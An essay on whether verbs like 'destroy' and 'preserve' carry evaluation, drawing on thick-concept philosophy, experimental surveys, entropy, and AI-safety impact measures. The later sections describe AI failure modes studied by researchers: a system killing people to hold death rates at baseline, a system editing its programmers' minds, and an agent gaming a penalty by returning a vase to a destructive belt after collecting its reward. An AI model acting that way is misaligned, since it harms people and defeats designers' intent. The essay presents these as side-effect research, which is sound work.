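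The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a later proposal of hers, which sets three conditions for a property to be evaluative. The property must be intrinsically linked to human concerns and purposes. Various lower-level features must each be able to give a thing the property, but none may be necessary. Those features must also not be enough on their own. Cruelty meets these conditions. A kick or a joke can make an act cruel, but neither does so in every setting.

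But evolutionary fitness, an organism's capacity to survive and reproduce in its environment, also seems to meet the three conditions. White fur can make a hare fit and a thick shell a tortoise, but white fur doesn't help once the snow has melted. Yet a biologist who calls a hare fit isn't evaluating it in the relevant sense. The encyclopedia treats fitness as linked to human concerns, which is perhaps the weakest part of the objection, since hares were fit or unfit before there were any humans. Roberts could require a link to *distinctively* human concerns, but the encyclopedia says this would exclude too much. "Destroyed" probably meets all three conditions, but if fitness does too, meeting them tells us little about whether "destroyed" is evaluative.

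Kirchin's account, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is more permissive. He thinks a concept can be evaluative in every use, even when the speaker takes no positive or negative stance. Whether it is evaluative is a matter of judgement, and probably depends on how central its positive and negative uses are to how people understand it. This has some appeal for "destroy", since someone who had heard the word only in reports about tumours, and never about homes or libraries, might seem to have missed part of its meaning. But on Kirchin's view even "contorted" and "similar" might count as evaluative. If they do, almost any account of the valley will contain evaluative words, including one that says the new marsh is similar to the old wetland. Calling all these words evaluative would not help a reader work out which of them could bias her against the dam.

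### Machines that learn evaluative words

A computer could be used to carry out McDowell's thought experiment, since it can learn to sort cases without having grown up in any community. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, has made a claim like McDowell's about machines. He thinks no system could learn a value-laden category, such as the "important" side effects of a cancer cure, from facts alone, because many different sets of goals are compatible with the same facts.

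One of his examples is "poison". A system with enough biological data could learn what any substance does to a human body. But people may use "poison" to mean something like a substance with bad effects, and some would call vodka a poison while others wouldn't. More data on what vodka does to the liver wouldn't tell the system whether a particular speaker would call it a poison.

Another example is the word "person". Suppose programmers train a system on many examples of people and of things that are not people, but never think to include a cryonically suspended brain, which is preserved at very low temperature in the hope of reviving it later. By most simple measures the brain is more like a rock than a living woman, so the system will probably classify it as a non-person, perhaps with great confidence. Yudkowsky thinks anyone who wants to avoid harming people should presume it is a person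 until proven otherwise. The reason for this presumption had no bearing on any of the training examples, so the system could not have learned it from them. Similarly, a system that had learned "destroyed" from smashed vases and burnt houses might have no basis for classifying a language that survives only in recordings.

Yudkowsky's claim is weaker than the claim that value-laden categories are shapeless. He thinks the boundary of such a category is so irregular that a purely factual description would be very long, but he doesn't say that no such description exists. On Väyrynen's strict definition, a category with a very long factual description could still have a non-evaluative shape. Yudkowsky advised looking for categories with simpler boundaries, such as "any impact" instead of "bad impact".

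*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI researchers now often write values and norms in ordinary language, in prompts and in longer documents about how a model should behave. They rely on large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text, to interpret the words. This practice assumes that the models can apply evaluative words fairly well, at least in ordinary cases.

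Unusual cases may be harder. Edelman and colleagues list several problems with the approach, including vague principles that fail in new contexts and need constant patching, and AI moderators that ban members of minorities for reclaiming slurs. Such a moderator makes much the same mistake as McDowell's outsider, since it recognises the word but misses the point of the rule against it. These examples illustrate a risk but don't show how often models make such mistakes. As a remedy, Edelman and colleagues recommend "thick models of value", which would represent the reasons behind a value as well as its wording, but they concede that these are still mostly theoretical.

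If a language model applied "cruel" and "ruined" just as thoughtful people do, even to cases unlike any in its training data, its success would not refute McDowell. The model would have learned from countless passages in which people call acts cruel, explain why, and argue with those who disagree, so it would not be his outsider. It would be closer to Williams's anthropologist, if she had read everything the community ever wrote. Its success would not refute Yudkowsky either, since he doubted that a system could find the boundary from facts alone or from a small set of examples. Developers train these models on text that could contain the very long description he thought necessary.

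If a model applied a word like "cruel" correctly to new cases, that would give some support to Jackson, Pettit and Smith, since the model would have found a pattern that carried over to those cases. But the pattern might be in people's evaluations. The model might classify a new act as cruel because people call similar acts "heartless", which wouldn't show that cruel acts resemble each other in any way that a person could describe without evaluating them. A failure would also be hard to interpret, because a model can misapply a word through poor reasoning about the facts.

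A fairer test would be to train a model only on text without evaluations, and then see whether it could learn from a few examples which things people call ruined. Whoever prepared the text would have to remove words like "cruel" and "heartless", but people who disagree about separability would also disagree about whether to remove "damaged" and "destroyed".

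## The view that "destroy" and "preserve" are not evaluative in meaning

The dispute over separability is mostly about whether the evaluation in the meaning of a word like "cruel" can be separated from the description. Väyrynen rejects the assumption that the meaning contains an evaluation in *The Lewd, the Rude and the Nasty* (2013). He agrees that people who call an act cruel usually convey that it is bad, but he thinks listeners gather this from how people use the word rather than from its meaning. If he is right, and "destroy" works in the same way, the villager who says "The dam destroyed the village" has not stated a criticism that a neutral writer would need to remove.

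### How speakers convey more than they state

Someone who answers a party invitation with "I have to work" conveys that she won't come, but she has only stated that she has to work, which would still be true if she turned up. Philosophers call what she conveys a conversational implicature, which a listener infers by assuming that the speaker is trying to be relevant and helpful. A conventional implicature comes from a particular word. "Shaq is tall but agile" is true whenever "Shaq is tall and agile" is true, but the word "but" adds that his agility is surprising. A presupposition is something a speaker takes for granted, such as that Anna used to smoke when the speaker says "Anna stopped smoking".

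Bedke (2014), in a review of *The Lewd, the Rude and the Nasty*, explains how an evaluation could arise on Väyrynen's account. Suppose only people who disapprove of sexually explicit shows call them lewd, and everyone knows this. A listener who hears a show called lewd will then infer that the speaker disapproves, because a speaker who didn't would know the word was misleading. In time the inference becomes routine. The speaker's main point is still that the show was lewd, and the disapproval stays in the background unless somebody challenges it. "Destroyed" might acquire a critical tone in a similar way if people reported destruction mostly when they objected to it.

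Väyrynen's evidence comes partly from projection. An implication projects if it survives when the speaker adds "not", "if" or "perhaps", or turns the sentence into a question. "Anna stopped smoking" implies that she used to smoke, and so does "Did Anna stop smoking?" What a speaker states does not normally project, since "The show isn't expensive" doesn't imply that the show is expensive. Väyrynen observes that people who see nothing wrong with explicit shows avoid saying "Madonna's show is lewd", but are also reluctant to say that it isn't lewd or to ask whether it is. If "lewd" simply meant something bad, they should be willing to deny that the show is lewd.

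Kyle, in *Review of The Lewd, the Rude, and the Nasty*, replies that a word can have one content that projects and another that doesn't. "Anna stopped smoking" projects that she used to smoke, but it also means that she no longer does. "Lewd" could likewise have one evaluative content that projects and another that doesn't. Kyle also explains some of the reluctance that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. A person who thinks that nothing is lewd will not say that a show might be, much as someone who doesn't believe in witches will not say that her neighbour might be one.

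The other main test is cancellation, in which a speaker denies an implication without taking back what she stated. "I have to work, but I don't mean that I won't come" sounds fine. "Isolde is chaste, but I'm not saying that's good in any way" sounds wrong to most people, including Väyrynen, who therefore denies that the evaluation is an ordinary conversational implicature. He relies on less direct cancellations, such as saying that Isolde is chaste, whether or not this is a good thing. In another example, from Matti Eklund, someone enjoys a carnival but complains that it wasn't lewd and hopes for better next year.

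Bedke finds some of Väyrynen's examples improper. He suspects that a speaker can sometimes make a good point by misusing a word, and that people who accept the examples are responding to the point. He thinks the evaluation may be a conventional implicature, like the contempt expressed by an ethnic slur. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thick terms and slurs behave differently in reports: someone can say that Pam thinks a show is lewd without criticising the show, whereas a slur tends to convey contempt even when the speaker is reporting somebody else's opinion. Felka and Franzén argue in *Thick Terms and Secondary Contents* that thick terms differ from slurs in ways that count against treating a thick term's evaluation as background at all.

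### Nine verbs

The dispute about "lewd" is hard to settle because the word's evaluation is difficult to cancel. The same tests give clearer results for some verbs of destruction and preservation. The evaluation tested in the table is that the change was bad or, for the last three verbs, that the thing was worth keeping. The verdicts are the author's own judgments rather than survey results, and other English speakers may disagree with some of them.

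| Verb | Can a speaker cancel the evaluation? | Does it survive "not" and "if"? | Can someone who rejects it use the word? |
|---|---|---|---|
| dismantle | Nothing to cancel | No | Yes |
| demolish | Yes, easily | No | Yes |
| destroy | Yes, easily | No | Yes |
| ruin | Only the view that the change was bad overall | No | Yes, if she agrees that the thing got worse |
| vandalise | With difficulty | Partly | Reluctantly |
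| desecrate | Hardly ever | Yes | Mainly when reporting other people's beliefs |
| keep | Nothing to cancel | No | Yes |
| preserve | Yes, easily | No | Yes |
| safeguard | Yes, with some strain | Weakly | Yes, though "entrench" may suit her better |

"The fire destroyed the barn, but I'm not saying that was a bad thing" sounds natural from a farmer who had planned to pull the barn down. "If the fire destroyed the barn, the insurer will pay" expresses no view on whether the fire was bad. "The dam didn't destroy the village" may seem to imply that destroying it would have been wrong, and so may "The dam didn't put the village under water", because most listeners think it is bad to flood a village, whichever verb the speaker chooses.

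A defender of evaluative meaning could say that "destroy" normally condemns, and that a surgeon who speaks approvingly of destroying a tumour is using the word in an unusual way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such reversals don't prove a word's meaning is neutral, since speakers can mean something other than what their words mean. But the surgeon isn't being ironic or stretching the word. Its meaning may instead allow different evaluations in different contexts, a view Jonathan Dancy has defended for thick terms. If so, a reader couldn't tell from "destroyed" alone whether the writer approved, and a neutral writer would have little reason to avoid it.

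"The rain ruined the wedding" seems to mean that the rain made the wedding worse as a wedding, which leaves open whether the rain was bad overall. Adding "but the wedding was no worse for it" comes close to a contradiction, yet a jilted lover could say with delight that the rain had ruined the wedding. Väyrynen can accept this, because he denies only that the overall evaluation is part of the word's meaning. He can allow the description itself to include an evaluation, as in Elstein and Hurka's analysis of "courageous".

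"Vandalise" is more like "lewd". Suppose a protester throws paint over a slave trader's statue and thinks she was right to. If a journalist asks whether she plans to vandalise any more statues, she will probably object to the question, and she may also reply that she didn't vandalise the first one. Her denial would make sense if "vandalise" meant damaging something wrongfully, though she may only be rejecting the journalist's choice of word.

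"Desecrate" has a clearer presupposition. Someone who says that soldiers didn't desecrate a shrine still implies that the shrine is sacred, at least to its worshippers. An atheist can use the word by relying on the worshippers' view. "Safeguard" similarly implies that something was in danger, but the speaker need not value that thing. A tenant could complain that a new law safeguards her landlord's privileges.

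"Preserve" seems to involve much less evaluation. A historian can say that a bog preserved a body without implying that anyone wanted it preserved. If she says that a council preserved a bus shelter, listeners will probably infer that the council valued it, because people seldom take trouble over things they don't value. But the historian need not share the council's evaluation.

On these verdicts, "destroy" and "preserve" are closer to "demolish" and "keep" than to "vandalise" and "safeguard". They may even be easier cases for Väyrynen than the words he chose. He appeals to Grice's Razor, the principle that we shouldn't put something into a word's meaning if general facts about conversation already explain it. Kyle replies that Väyrynen also needs "lewd" to mean something, such as a sexual display that goes beyond conventional limits. Väyrynen's opponents could replace "goes beyond conventional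 limits" with "is bad in a certain way" without making the definition more complicated. This replacement would fail for "destroy", because the surgeon destroys the tumour even though the change is good.

### Experiments on taking back an evaluation

Philosophers disagree about how these sentences sound, so Willemsen and Reuter surveyed 205 English speakers for *Separability and the Effect of Valence* (2020). Participants read sentences in which Sally took back part of what she had just conveyed, then rated, from 1 ("definitely not") to 9 ("definitely yes"), whether she had contradicted herself. The average was 7.17 for negative thick terms such as "cruel" and 5.81 for positive ones such as "honest".

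Willemsen and Reuter tested the difference again in *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive* (2021). They analysed answers from 779 people and used six negative and six positive words to describe a person's behaviour or character. A typical sentence was "Amy is rude, but by that I am not saying something negative about Amy". For comparison, other participants read sentences that took back a conversational implicature or part of a word's literal meaning, as when Sally calls something a couch but adds that she isn't saying it is furniture.

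| What Sally took back | Average contradiction rating |
|---|---|
| An implicature that depends on the situation | 2.70 |
| An implicature that holds in most situations | 3.04 |
| The evaluation in a positive word, about behaviour | 5.98 |
| The evaluation in a positive word, about character | 6.22 |
| The evaluation in a negative word, about character | 7.21 |
| The evaluation in a negative word, about behaviour | 7.29 |
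| Part of the literal meaning | 7.33 |

Willemsen and Reuter conclude that the results favour the view that the evaluation is part of the meaning. The results are strong evidence that the evaluation isn't an ordinary conversational implicature, but Väyrynen doesn't treat it as one, because speakers can't cancel it so directly. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he notes that the experiment didn't test sentences with "whether or not", which matter more for his account. Willemsen and Reuter also concede that conventional implicatures and presuppositions would be hard to cancel.

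The gap between positive and negative words surprised both sides. For behaviour, the averages ranged from 5.12 for "honest" to 8.05 for "cruel". The gap wasn't simply due to the negative words being stronger, because in a follow-up with 399 people, Willemsen and Reuter found that participants rated the goodness of the positive behaviour as more intense (8.1 out of 9) than the badness of the negative behaviour (7.1). Participants might have found it easier to imagine someone being too honest than too cruel, but this explains less well why the gap also appeared for character, since it is harder to see why honesty would be a bad character trait.

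Willemsen and Reuter also suggest that people may be less willing to let a speaker take back an insult, because insults damage reputations. If so, some participants may have given high ratings because they disapproved of what Sally was doing rather than because her words were inconsistent.

Willemsen, Baumgartner and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluative Deflation, Social Expectations, and the Zone of Moral Indifference*, examined whether speakers can use positive words without praising anyone. A speaker who denies that "honest" was a compliment might mean it as a criticism, so the speakers in the test statements added that they meant the word "in a fully neutral way". 700 people each rated one such statement. Ratings for positive thick terms averaged 4.90, just below the midpoint of 5, while the average for negative ones was clearly above it. The most common ratings for positive terms were 1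 and 9, so people disagreed sharply even though the average was near the midpoint.

Their explanation is that people expect a minimum of decency from each other. Calling a cashier honest because she gave the right change may only mean that she did what she should. In a second study, with 340 people, participants placed positive behaviour closer than negative behaviour to what they expected of others. In a third, participants thought a positive word expressed little or no praise when the person had only met an expectation, and considerable praise when she had exceeded it. If this extends to verbs, saying that an archivist preserved the documents in her care may hardly praise her.

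In the 2024 study, "good", "great" and "ideal" averaged only 5.57, although they are among the most clearly evaluative words. This is a reason for caution about the whole method. If many people let a speaker call something good "in a fully neutral way", a successful cancellation can't by itself show that the evaluation lies outside the meaning. Bianca Cepollaro makes a related point in her commentary on Willemsen, in *Metaethics and Experimental Philosophy*. She thinks a defender of evaluative meaning can say that participants interpreted the words non-literally to avoid a contradiction. An opponent can say that the evaluation is separate from the meaning but so routine that people find it hard to ignore.

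Willemsen also describes an experiment with Judith Martens in which a speaker called an act cruel but denied saying that the person should have acted differently. For every thick term tested, participants' contradiction ratings were below the midpoint of the scale. A villager could likewise consider the flooding a terrible loss without claiming that the company should have left the valley alone, since the city may have had no other source of water.

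All these experiments used words for people and their behaviour, so they are only indirect evidence about "destroy" and "preserve". The verdicts in the table of verbs would be easy to test in the same way. Participants could rate "The fire destroyed the barn, but by that I am not saying that anything bad happened", and then the same sentence with "library" in place of "barn". A large difference between the ratings would suggest that much of the evaluation came from what participants thought of the building.

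### Negative associations

A word can have unpleasant associations without expressing a judgement. "Tumour" has such associations, but a pathologist who writes that a sample contains a tumour hasn't evaluated it. Many people would probably call "destroy" a negative word, and it may have negative associations because they have heard it in reports of wars, fires and floods. But a rating of how pleasant a word feels measures what comes to mind when people read it, not whether a person who uses it has committed herself to a judgement.

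A better test would compare "destroy" with descriptive words that feel equally unpleasant. *Thickness is more than affective valence* takes this approach to thick terms in English, Dutch and Italian, testing whether their effects on people depend only on how positive or negative the words feel. If "destroy" behaved just like "tumour" or "earthquake" in such a comparison, its unpleasantness would be no reason to think its meaning is evaluative.

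A word's associations can still influence a reader. A surveyor who wrote "destroyed" forty times in a report on the valley might turn readers against the dam, even if every sentence was neutral in meaning. She could write "demolished" for the houses the company pulled down and "flooded" for the fields, which would also be more precise.

### What neutral wording would settle

If "destroyed" is not evaluative in meaning, it can be neutral in wording, and the puzzle that Foot's argument raised about the valley disappears. As Väyrynen's account implies, readers may still infer that a surveyor who uses the word disapproves. She can discourage this inference by writing, "Whether or not the reservoir was worth it, the dam destroyed the village."

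The engineer could accept that her sentence expresses no criticism and still think it false. A purely descriptive meaning may leave it unclear how much of a village must be lost before the village counts as destroyed, just as the meaning of "bald" doesn't specify a number of hairs. A neutrally worded report can also be selective, for example if it lists the destroyed buildings but omits the parish records the villagers took with them.

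## The view that destruction can be measured

The villager and the engineer might stop arguing about whether the village counts as destroyed if they could measure how destroyed it is. Hectares and species counts can measure the destruction of wetlands, but not of archives or languages. Physicists and computer scientists have developed measures that apply to almost anything, which raises the hope that one of them could identify destruction without anyone first deciding what is worth keeping.

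### Entropy and the describer's variables

Entropy is an obvious candidate, because people often describe it as disorder, and a ruined house looks more disordered than an intact one. Physicists define it more precisely. A chemist who describes a gas by its pressure, volume and temperature leaves open where each molecule is and how fast it is moving, so a vast number of detailed arrangements, or microstates, fit her description. If W is the number of microstates that fit, the entropy S is

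*S = k log W*

where k is a constant of nature and "log" is the natural logarithm. The second law of thermodynamics is, roughly, that the total entropy of an isolated system almost never falls.

W counts the arrangements that fit a description, so it depends on what the description includes. Jaynes (1992) concludes in *The Gibbs Paradox* that two experimenters can assign different entropies to a gas in the same microstate without either being wrong.

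His argument starts from a standard example. A partition divides a box in half, with one mole of gas on each side at the same temperature and pressure. When someone removes the partition, the gases spread through the whole box. If the gases are different, each doubles in volume and its entropy rises by R ln 2, where R is the gas constant (8.314 joules per kelvin per mole). The total rise is 2R ln 2, or about 11.5 joules per kelvin. If both sides hold the same gas, the molecules mix just as thoroughly but the entropy doesn't rise. The physicist J. Willard Gibbs noticed in the 1870s that the rise is the same however similar the two gases are, as long as they differ.

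Jaynes then supposes that argon comes in two kinds that nobody can yet tell apart. They differ only in that one dissolves in "whifnium", an element that chemists won't discover until the next century. A chemist who mixes the two kinds today will record no rise in entropy, and all her measurements will be consistent with that. A chemist who has whifnium will record a rise of 11.5 joules per kelvin for the same process, even if every atom follows the same path.

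The later figure has practical consequences. A whifnium piston lets one kind of argon through and blocks the other, so the blocked gas pushes the piston as it expands. With a second piston, made of another imaginary element that blocks the other kind, the chemist can extract about 3,500 joules of work at 300 kelvin, enough to lift a 70-kilogram person five metres. The earlier chemist could extract no work because she had no way to control the two kinds separately.

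The two chemists would also disagree about how to undo the mixing. The earlier one can restore the original state by sliding the partition back, since each half then holds one mole of argon, as before. The later one has to return each kind of argon to its own side. Jaynes traces the apparent paradox to "what you and I mean by the words 'restore' and 'reversible'". People could disagree about the valley for the same reason. An engineer who tracks only the village's name and number of households could say the company restored it four kilometres away, but a villager who also tracks the graves could not say this.

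Some physicists object that this makes entropy subjective. Jaynes replies that the number of fish a person catches is an objective fact, even though it depends on her knowledge of how fish behave. McGlynn (2025) considers his treatment of the paradox logically consistent, and *Classical Resolution of the Gibbs Paradox from the Equal Probability Principle* (2026), like Jaynes, interprets entropy as a measure of ignorance rather than disorder.

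The reply also matters for neutrality, because it shows that a measure can depend on a describer's choices without depending on her values. The chemist chooses her variables because she can measure and control them, and she needn't care what happens to the argon. Once she has stated the variables, anyone can check her figure.

### A burnt manuscript and burnt blank paper

Entropy is a poor measure of destruction for a different reason. It rises by nearly the same amount when a fire burns the only manuscript of a novel as when it burns the same weight of blank paper. Burning a kilogram of paper releases roughly 16 million joules, which raises the entropy of a room at 300 kelvin by about 50,000 joules per kelvin. The ink makes a small difference, but a stack of scribbles could contain just as much ink.

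Losing the text hardly affects the total. A novel of 400,000 characters, at a generous eight bits per character, contains 3.2 million bits. Each bit corresponds to an entropy of k ln 2, or about 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, so the text accounts for about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per kelvin. That is more than a billion trillion times smaller than the effect of burning the paper. A physicist would therefore get almost the same number for both fires even if she counted every letter.

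Preserving things also produces entropy. A museum freezer that uses 100 watts to keep a specimen from rotting adds about as much entropy to its surroundings in two days as burning a kilogram of paper. If destruction meant a rise in total entropy, the freezer would count as destructive, and a cement works would probably count as more destructive than a fire in a small archive.

Counting bits of information instead of joules per kelvin would distinguish the novel from the blank paper, but it would also make burning a page of random letters a greater loss than burning a page of the novel. The random page contains more information because a reader can guess many of the novel's letters from the ones before. The novel's loss is notable because people could read it and no other copy existed, and neither fact affects the number of bits on a page.

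### Floridi's damage to information objects

Luciano Floridi has tried to describe destruction in informational terms that apply to everything. He and J. W. Sanders borrow the idea of an object from computer programming, where an object combines data with the operations it can perform. For example, a parish register on a computer might combine names and dates with operations for searching them and adding new ones. Floridi holds that people can also describe a table, a human being or a speck of dust as an information object.

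In *Artificial Evil and the Foundation of Computer Ethics*, Floridi and Sanders define an evil action as one that damages an object's welfare "severely and unnecessarily", or could do so. They describe an object's welfare in terms of its data and operations. On this view, a program could damage the register by scrambling the names or disabling the search. They prefer "damage" to "harm" because "harm" suggests a victim with a nervous system, and they treat annihilation as the most severe damage. They also call such damage an increase in entropy, though not in the physicist's sense.

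In *Entropy as Evil in Information Ethics*, Floridi and Sanders characterise evil actions as those that increase an "entropy ordering". They write that their formal notion, which they call entropy structure, "encapsulates human value judgement" about computer environments. Keeping the ordering but dropping the word "evil" would therefore not make the measure neutral, because the ordering would still reflect the judgements they had built into it.

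Brey (2008), in *Do We Have Moral Duties Towards Information Objects?*, objects to Floridi's further claim that every information object has some value in itself. If things have value simply as information objects, a work of Shakespeare is worth no more than a piece of pulp fiction, and a human being no more than a vat of toxic waste. Floridi could reply that some objects have extra value for other reasons, but Brey points out that Floridi's theory doesn't supply those reasons. This objection is strong against the theory as a guide to action but weaker against a neutral measure, since someone who wants to record losses without judging them might prefer not to rank Shakespeare above pulp fiction.

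Brey also objects that an object contains information only relative to the concepts of whoever receives it, which is a more serious problem for a neutral measure. A person can tell from a tree's rings that it is fifty years old, but only because she has the concepts of a tree, a ring and a year, which a Martian might lack. Similarly, ethanol and methanol are different by some criteria but the same by others, since both are alcohols. As with the two kinds of argon, how much information a fire destroyed depends on which differences the describer recognises.

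Floridi answers that reality ultimately consists of differences that exist whether or not anyone notices them. But he also holds that nobody can know these differences as they are in themselves, so a surveyor could not count them. Capurro, in *On Floridi's Metaphysical Foundation of Information Ecology*, dismisses the "infosphere", Floridi's name for all information objects taken together, as a "Platonic phantasy". Even if Capurro is wrong, the infosphere may not provide a usable measure of what the dam did.

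### "Any impact" instead of "bad impact"

AI safety researchers had a more practical reason to look for a measure. They wanted an AI system to complete a task without wrecking things its designers had forgotten to mention. For this purpose, Yudkowsky advised specifying "any impact" instead of "bad impact". Similarly, a farmer who doesn't want a visitor to break his valuable tools can tell her to touch nothing in the shed. The instruction is broader than necessary, but she can follow it without knowing which tools are valuable.

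Arbital's *Low impact*, a reference page by Yudkowsky, develops the proposal through the example of an AI system told to paint all cars pink. He hopes that a system that minimised its impact would not use tiny machines that keep copying themselves after painting the cars. He considers defining impact as the number of things the system affects, but every action affects everything at least slightly. Even a twitch of the thumb sends out gravitational ripples. Every action would therefore receive the maximum penalty, which would give the system no reason to choose one action over another.

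A better definition might compare the world after the system acts with the world as it would have been if the system had done nothing, and add up how far the atoms have moved. But Arbital lists several ways in which this could go wrong:

- A system that cured cancer might kill people in other ways to keep the death rate where it would have been.
- Because any movement eventually changes the weather, a system might treat a deliberate hurricane as no worse than flapping a butterfly's wings.
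- A system might take control of the weather, or edit its programmers' minds, to keep the world as it would have been without its intervention.

To prevent the first of these, designers would have to permit some consequences of the task. People should notice that their cars are pink, and a cure for cancer should reduce the number of deaths. But if the machines in the paint copy themselves, that is also a consequence of painting the cars. Yudkowsky concedes that the difference between an "okay" change and a "bad" one is value-laden, and that a measure that relied on it would lose the simplicity that made "any impact" attractive. He hopes for a more abstract way to separate the two, but *How much can value learning be disentangled* argues that a fully general AI system that has low impact but is indifferent to values is probably impossible.

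Even a perfect measure of impact would not measure destruction, because both building and demolishing a church move many stones. A surveyor who reported only the size of the change could stay neutral between the villager and the engineer, but a reader couldn't tell from her figure whether the valley had gained or lost a village.

Yudkowsky also suggests a more modest use for an impact measure, ranking a plan's effects by size so that people can check the largest ones. In the discussion attached to *Low impact*, one participant thinks a system could learn to predict which changes people would call important, using the size of a change as a clue. Another worries about too many false alarms. Ten checkers might manage 40 detailed checks and 400 quick ones a day, so they would miss a catastrophe ranked thousandth. Similarly, a surveyor who listed only the largest changes in the valley might leave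 out the graves.

### Relative reachability

A measure developed at DeepMind comes closer to what people mean by destruction, because it depends on whether anyone can undo a change. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) applies the measure to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards. The method subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the agent's actions put states of the world out of reach. The penalty should stop an agent from smashing a vase to save a few seconds, but a large enough reward for an omelette should still lead it to break some eggs.

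The simplest version would ask only whether the agent could still return to the baseline. But one irreversible act is enough to make a return impossible, so an agent that had broken one vase would receive the maximum penalty and would have no reason to spare a hundred others. Krakovna and colleagues therefore look at every state the world could be in:

*d(s; b) = (1/N) × the sum, over all N states x, of max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)*

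Here s is the actual state, b is the baseline and R(s; x) is the reachability of x from s. In the simplest case, R is 1 if the agent can reach x and 0 if it can't. The formula averages the loss of reachability over all states, counting any gain as zero. A score of 0 means the agent can still reach everything it could have reached from the baseline.

A designer can also make slow routes count for less by applying a discount factor. With a factor of 0.99 per step, a state ten steps away has a reachability of 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. The choice of factor can affect whether a change looks destructive. Suppose someone could drain the reservoir and rebuild the village in ten years. Without a discount, the village's reachability stays at 1, so the measure records no loss. With a discount factor of 0.9 per year, its reachability drops to about 0.35.

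The score also depends on how gains are counted. A new marsh in the next valley might open up new possibilities, but it would not reduce the score for the states that the flooding made unreachable. A designer could instead count both gains and losses as deviations, in which case the marsh would increase the score. Krakovna and colleagues considered both versions, but their formula doesn't determine which one fits the ordinary meaning of "destroy".

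### Dividing up the states of a vase

A small example shows how much the score depends on what counts as a single state. Suppose a vase is either intact or broken, and is in either the kitchen or the hall, which gives four states. The agent can carry the vase or its pieces between the rooms, and can break the vase but not mend it.

The baseline is an intact vase in the kitchen, from which the agent can reach all four states. If it breaks the vase, it can still reach "broken in the kitchen" and "broken in the hall", but neither state in which the vase is intact. Reachability has fallen from 1 to 0 for two of the four states, so the score is 2/4, or 0.5.

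Now suppose the designer distinguishes ten arrangements of the shards in each room, and the agent can turn any arrangement into any other. There are still two intact states, but now twenty broken ones. Breaking the vase puts the same two states out of reach, but the score falls to 2/22, or about 0.09. If the designer instead distinguishes ten directions in which the intact vase's handle can point in each room, the score rises to 20/22.

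| What the designer distinguishes | Number of states | States out of reach | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the room | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| The room, and whether the vase is intact | 4 | 2 | 0.50 |
| These, plus ten arrangements of the shards | 22 | 2 | 0.09 |
| The room and whether the vase is intact, plus ten positions of the intact vase | 22 | 20 | 0.91 |

The agent does the same thing to the same vase in every row. For someone who distinguishes only the rooms, as for the chemist without whifnium, nothing has happened that can't be undone. The chemist's choice depended on what she could control, but a designer who groups all the shards together probably does so because nobody cares how the pieces of a broken vase lie. An archaeologist reconstructing a pot might care a great deal. Although the formula is neutral, the designer makes a judgement about what matters when grouping the states.

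*The mathematics of reduced impact* similarly warns that when a measure relies on a coarse description of the world, that description may group together worlds that people find very different, or separate worlds that they consider virtually identical.

A defender could try to avoid the choice by counting every physical microstate separately, but breaking a vase would then score almost zero, because there are far more ways for shards to lie on a floor than for a vase to be whole. The agent also couldn't recreate an exact microstate in practice. Krakovna and colleagues offer a variant for large worlds that gives partial credit for getting close to a state, but somebody then has to define closeness. A glued vase is close to the original if its owner wants to put flowers in it, but perhaps not if she wants to sell it.

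They also suggest giving some states more weight than others, because people care much more about being able to reach some states. If the designer gave each of the twenty shard states a tenth of the normal weight and divided by the total weight, breaking the vase would score 0.5 again. They think a system could learn the weights from human feedback. The weights might well make the measure more useful, but they would do so by adding an evaluation.

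Like a count of hectares, the measure can still be useful to people who agree on what to count. But much of the disagreement between the engineer and the villager is about what to count.

### Baselines and kinds of waste

The baseline raises a separate difficulty, which Krakovna and colleagues illustrate with two vases. An agent has broken the first vase and left the second intact. If both vases are intact in the baseline, the score is 0.5. If only the second is broken in the baseline, one vase survives in both the baseline and the actual outcome, but the score is still 0.25, because the agent has lost the possibility of an intact first vase beside a broken second one.

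They also tested different baselines in small simulated grid worlds. In one world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent with the relative reachability penalty took the sushi off the belt, because the person eating it would have been an irreversible change. In another world, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt that would have carried it to destruction. When the baseline was what would have happened if the agent had never acted, and slower routes to a state counted for less, the agent took the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt, because the vase breaks in that baseline and keeping it safe counted as a deviation.

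Their preferred baseline, which compares the agent's latest action with doing nothing at that moment, avoided both problems. With it, the relative reachability penalty performed well in all three main test worlds. But three tiny worlds are weak evidence about larger ones, and the exact calculation compares every pair of states, which would be impractical in any realistic setting.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, identified further problems with this approach. Doing nothing isn't always safe, since a car on a motorway will probably crash if its driver does nothing. Similarly, if the baseline for an ageing dam above a village was a burst dam, the company that maintained it could claim that almost anything it did preserved the village.

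Lindner and colleagues also think the preferred baseline removes too much of an agent's incentive to undo its effects. An agent that goes shopping may leave the front door open, and the wind may then knock over a vase. People would want the agent to close the door behind it. But the penalty for the vase falls on opening the door, whether or not the agent then closes it, so the agent has no reason to close it. They conclude that researchers need a baseline that discourages an agent from undoing the point of its task but allows it to clean up after itself. Telling these apart requires knowing what the task was for.

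Chaotic environments can pose a further problem, because even a small movement may change the weather. A strong penalty for such changes could stop the agent from doing anything, while a weak one might not prevent a serious side effect. A coarser description of the world may not help, because it would still show the change in weather.

Lindner and colleagues' clearest example is about measuring deviation from the baseline. An AI system runs a chemical plant and pays a penalty for each kilogram of waste. One reaction produces a large amount of harmless oxygen, and another produces less waste, most of it toxic. The penalty favours the toxic reaction. A stronger penalty might shut the plant down, and a weaker one wouldn't teach the system which waste is poisonous. A penalty on every change would also discourage the system from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it could do so at no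 cost. Lindner and colleagues argue that measures of deviation still need some notion of value, and that specifying it remains an open problem. A related measure by Alexander Turner replaces reachable states with achievable goals, so the designer has to choose the goals.

### "Destructive" operations in software

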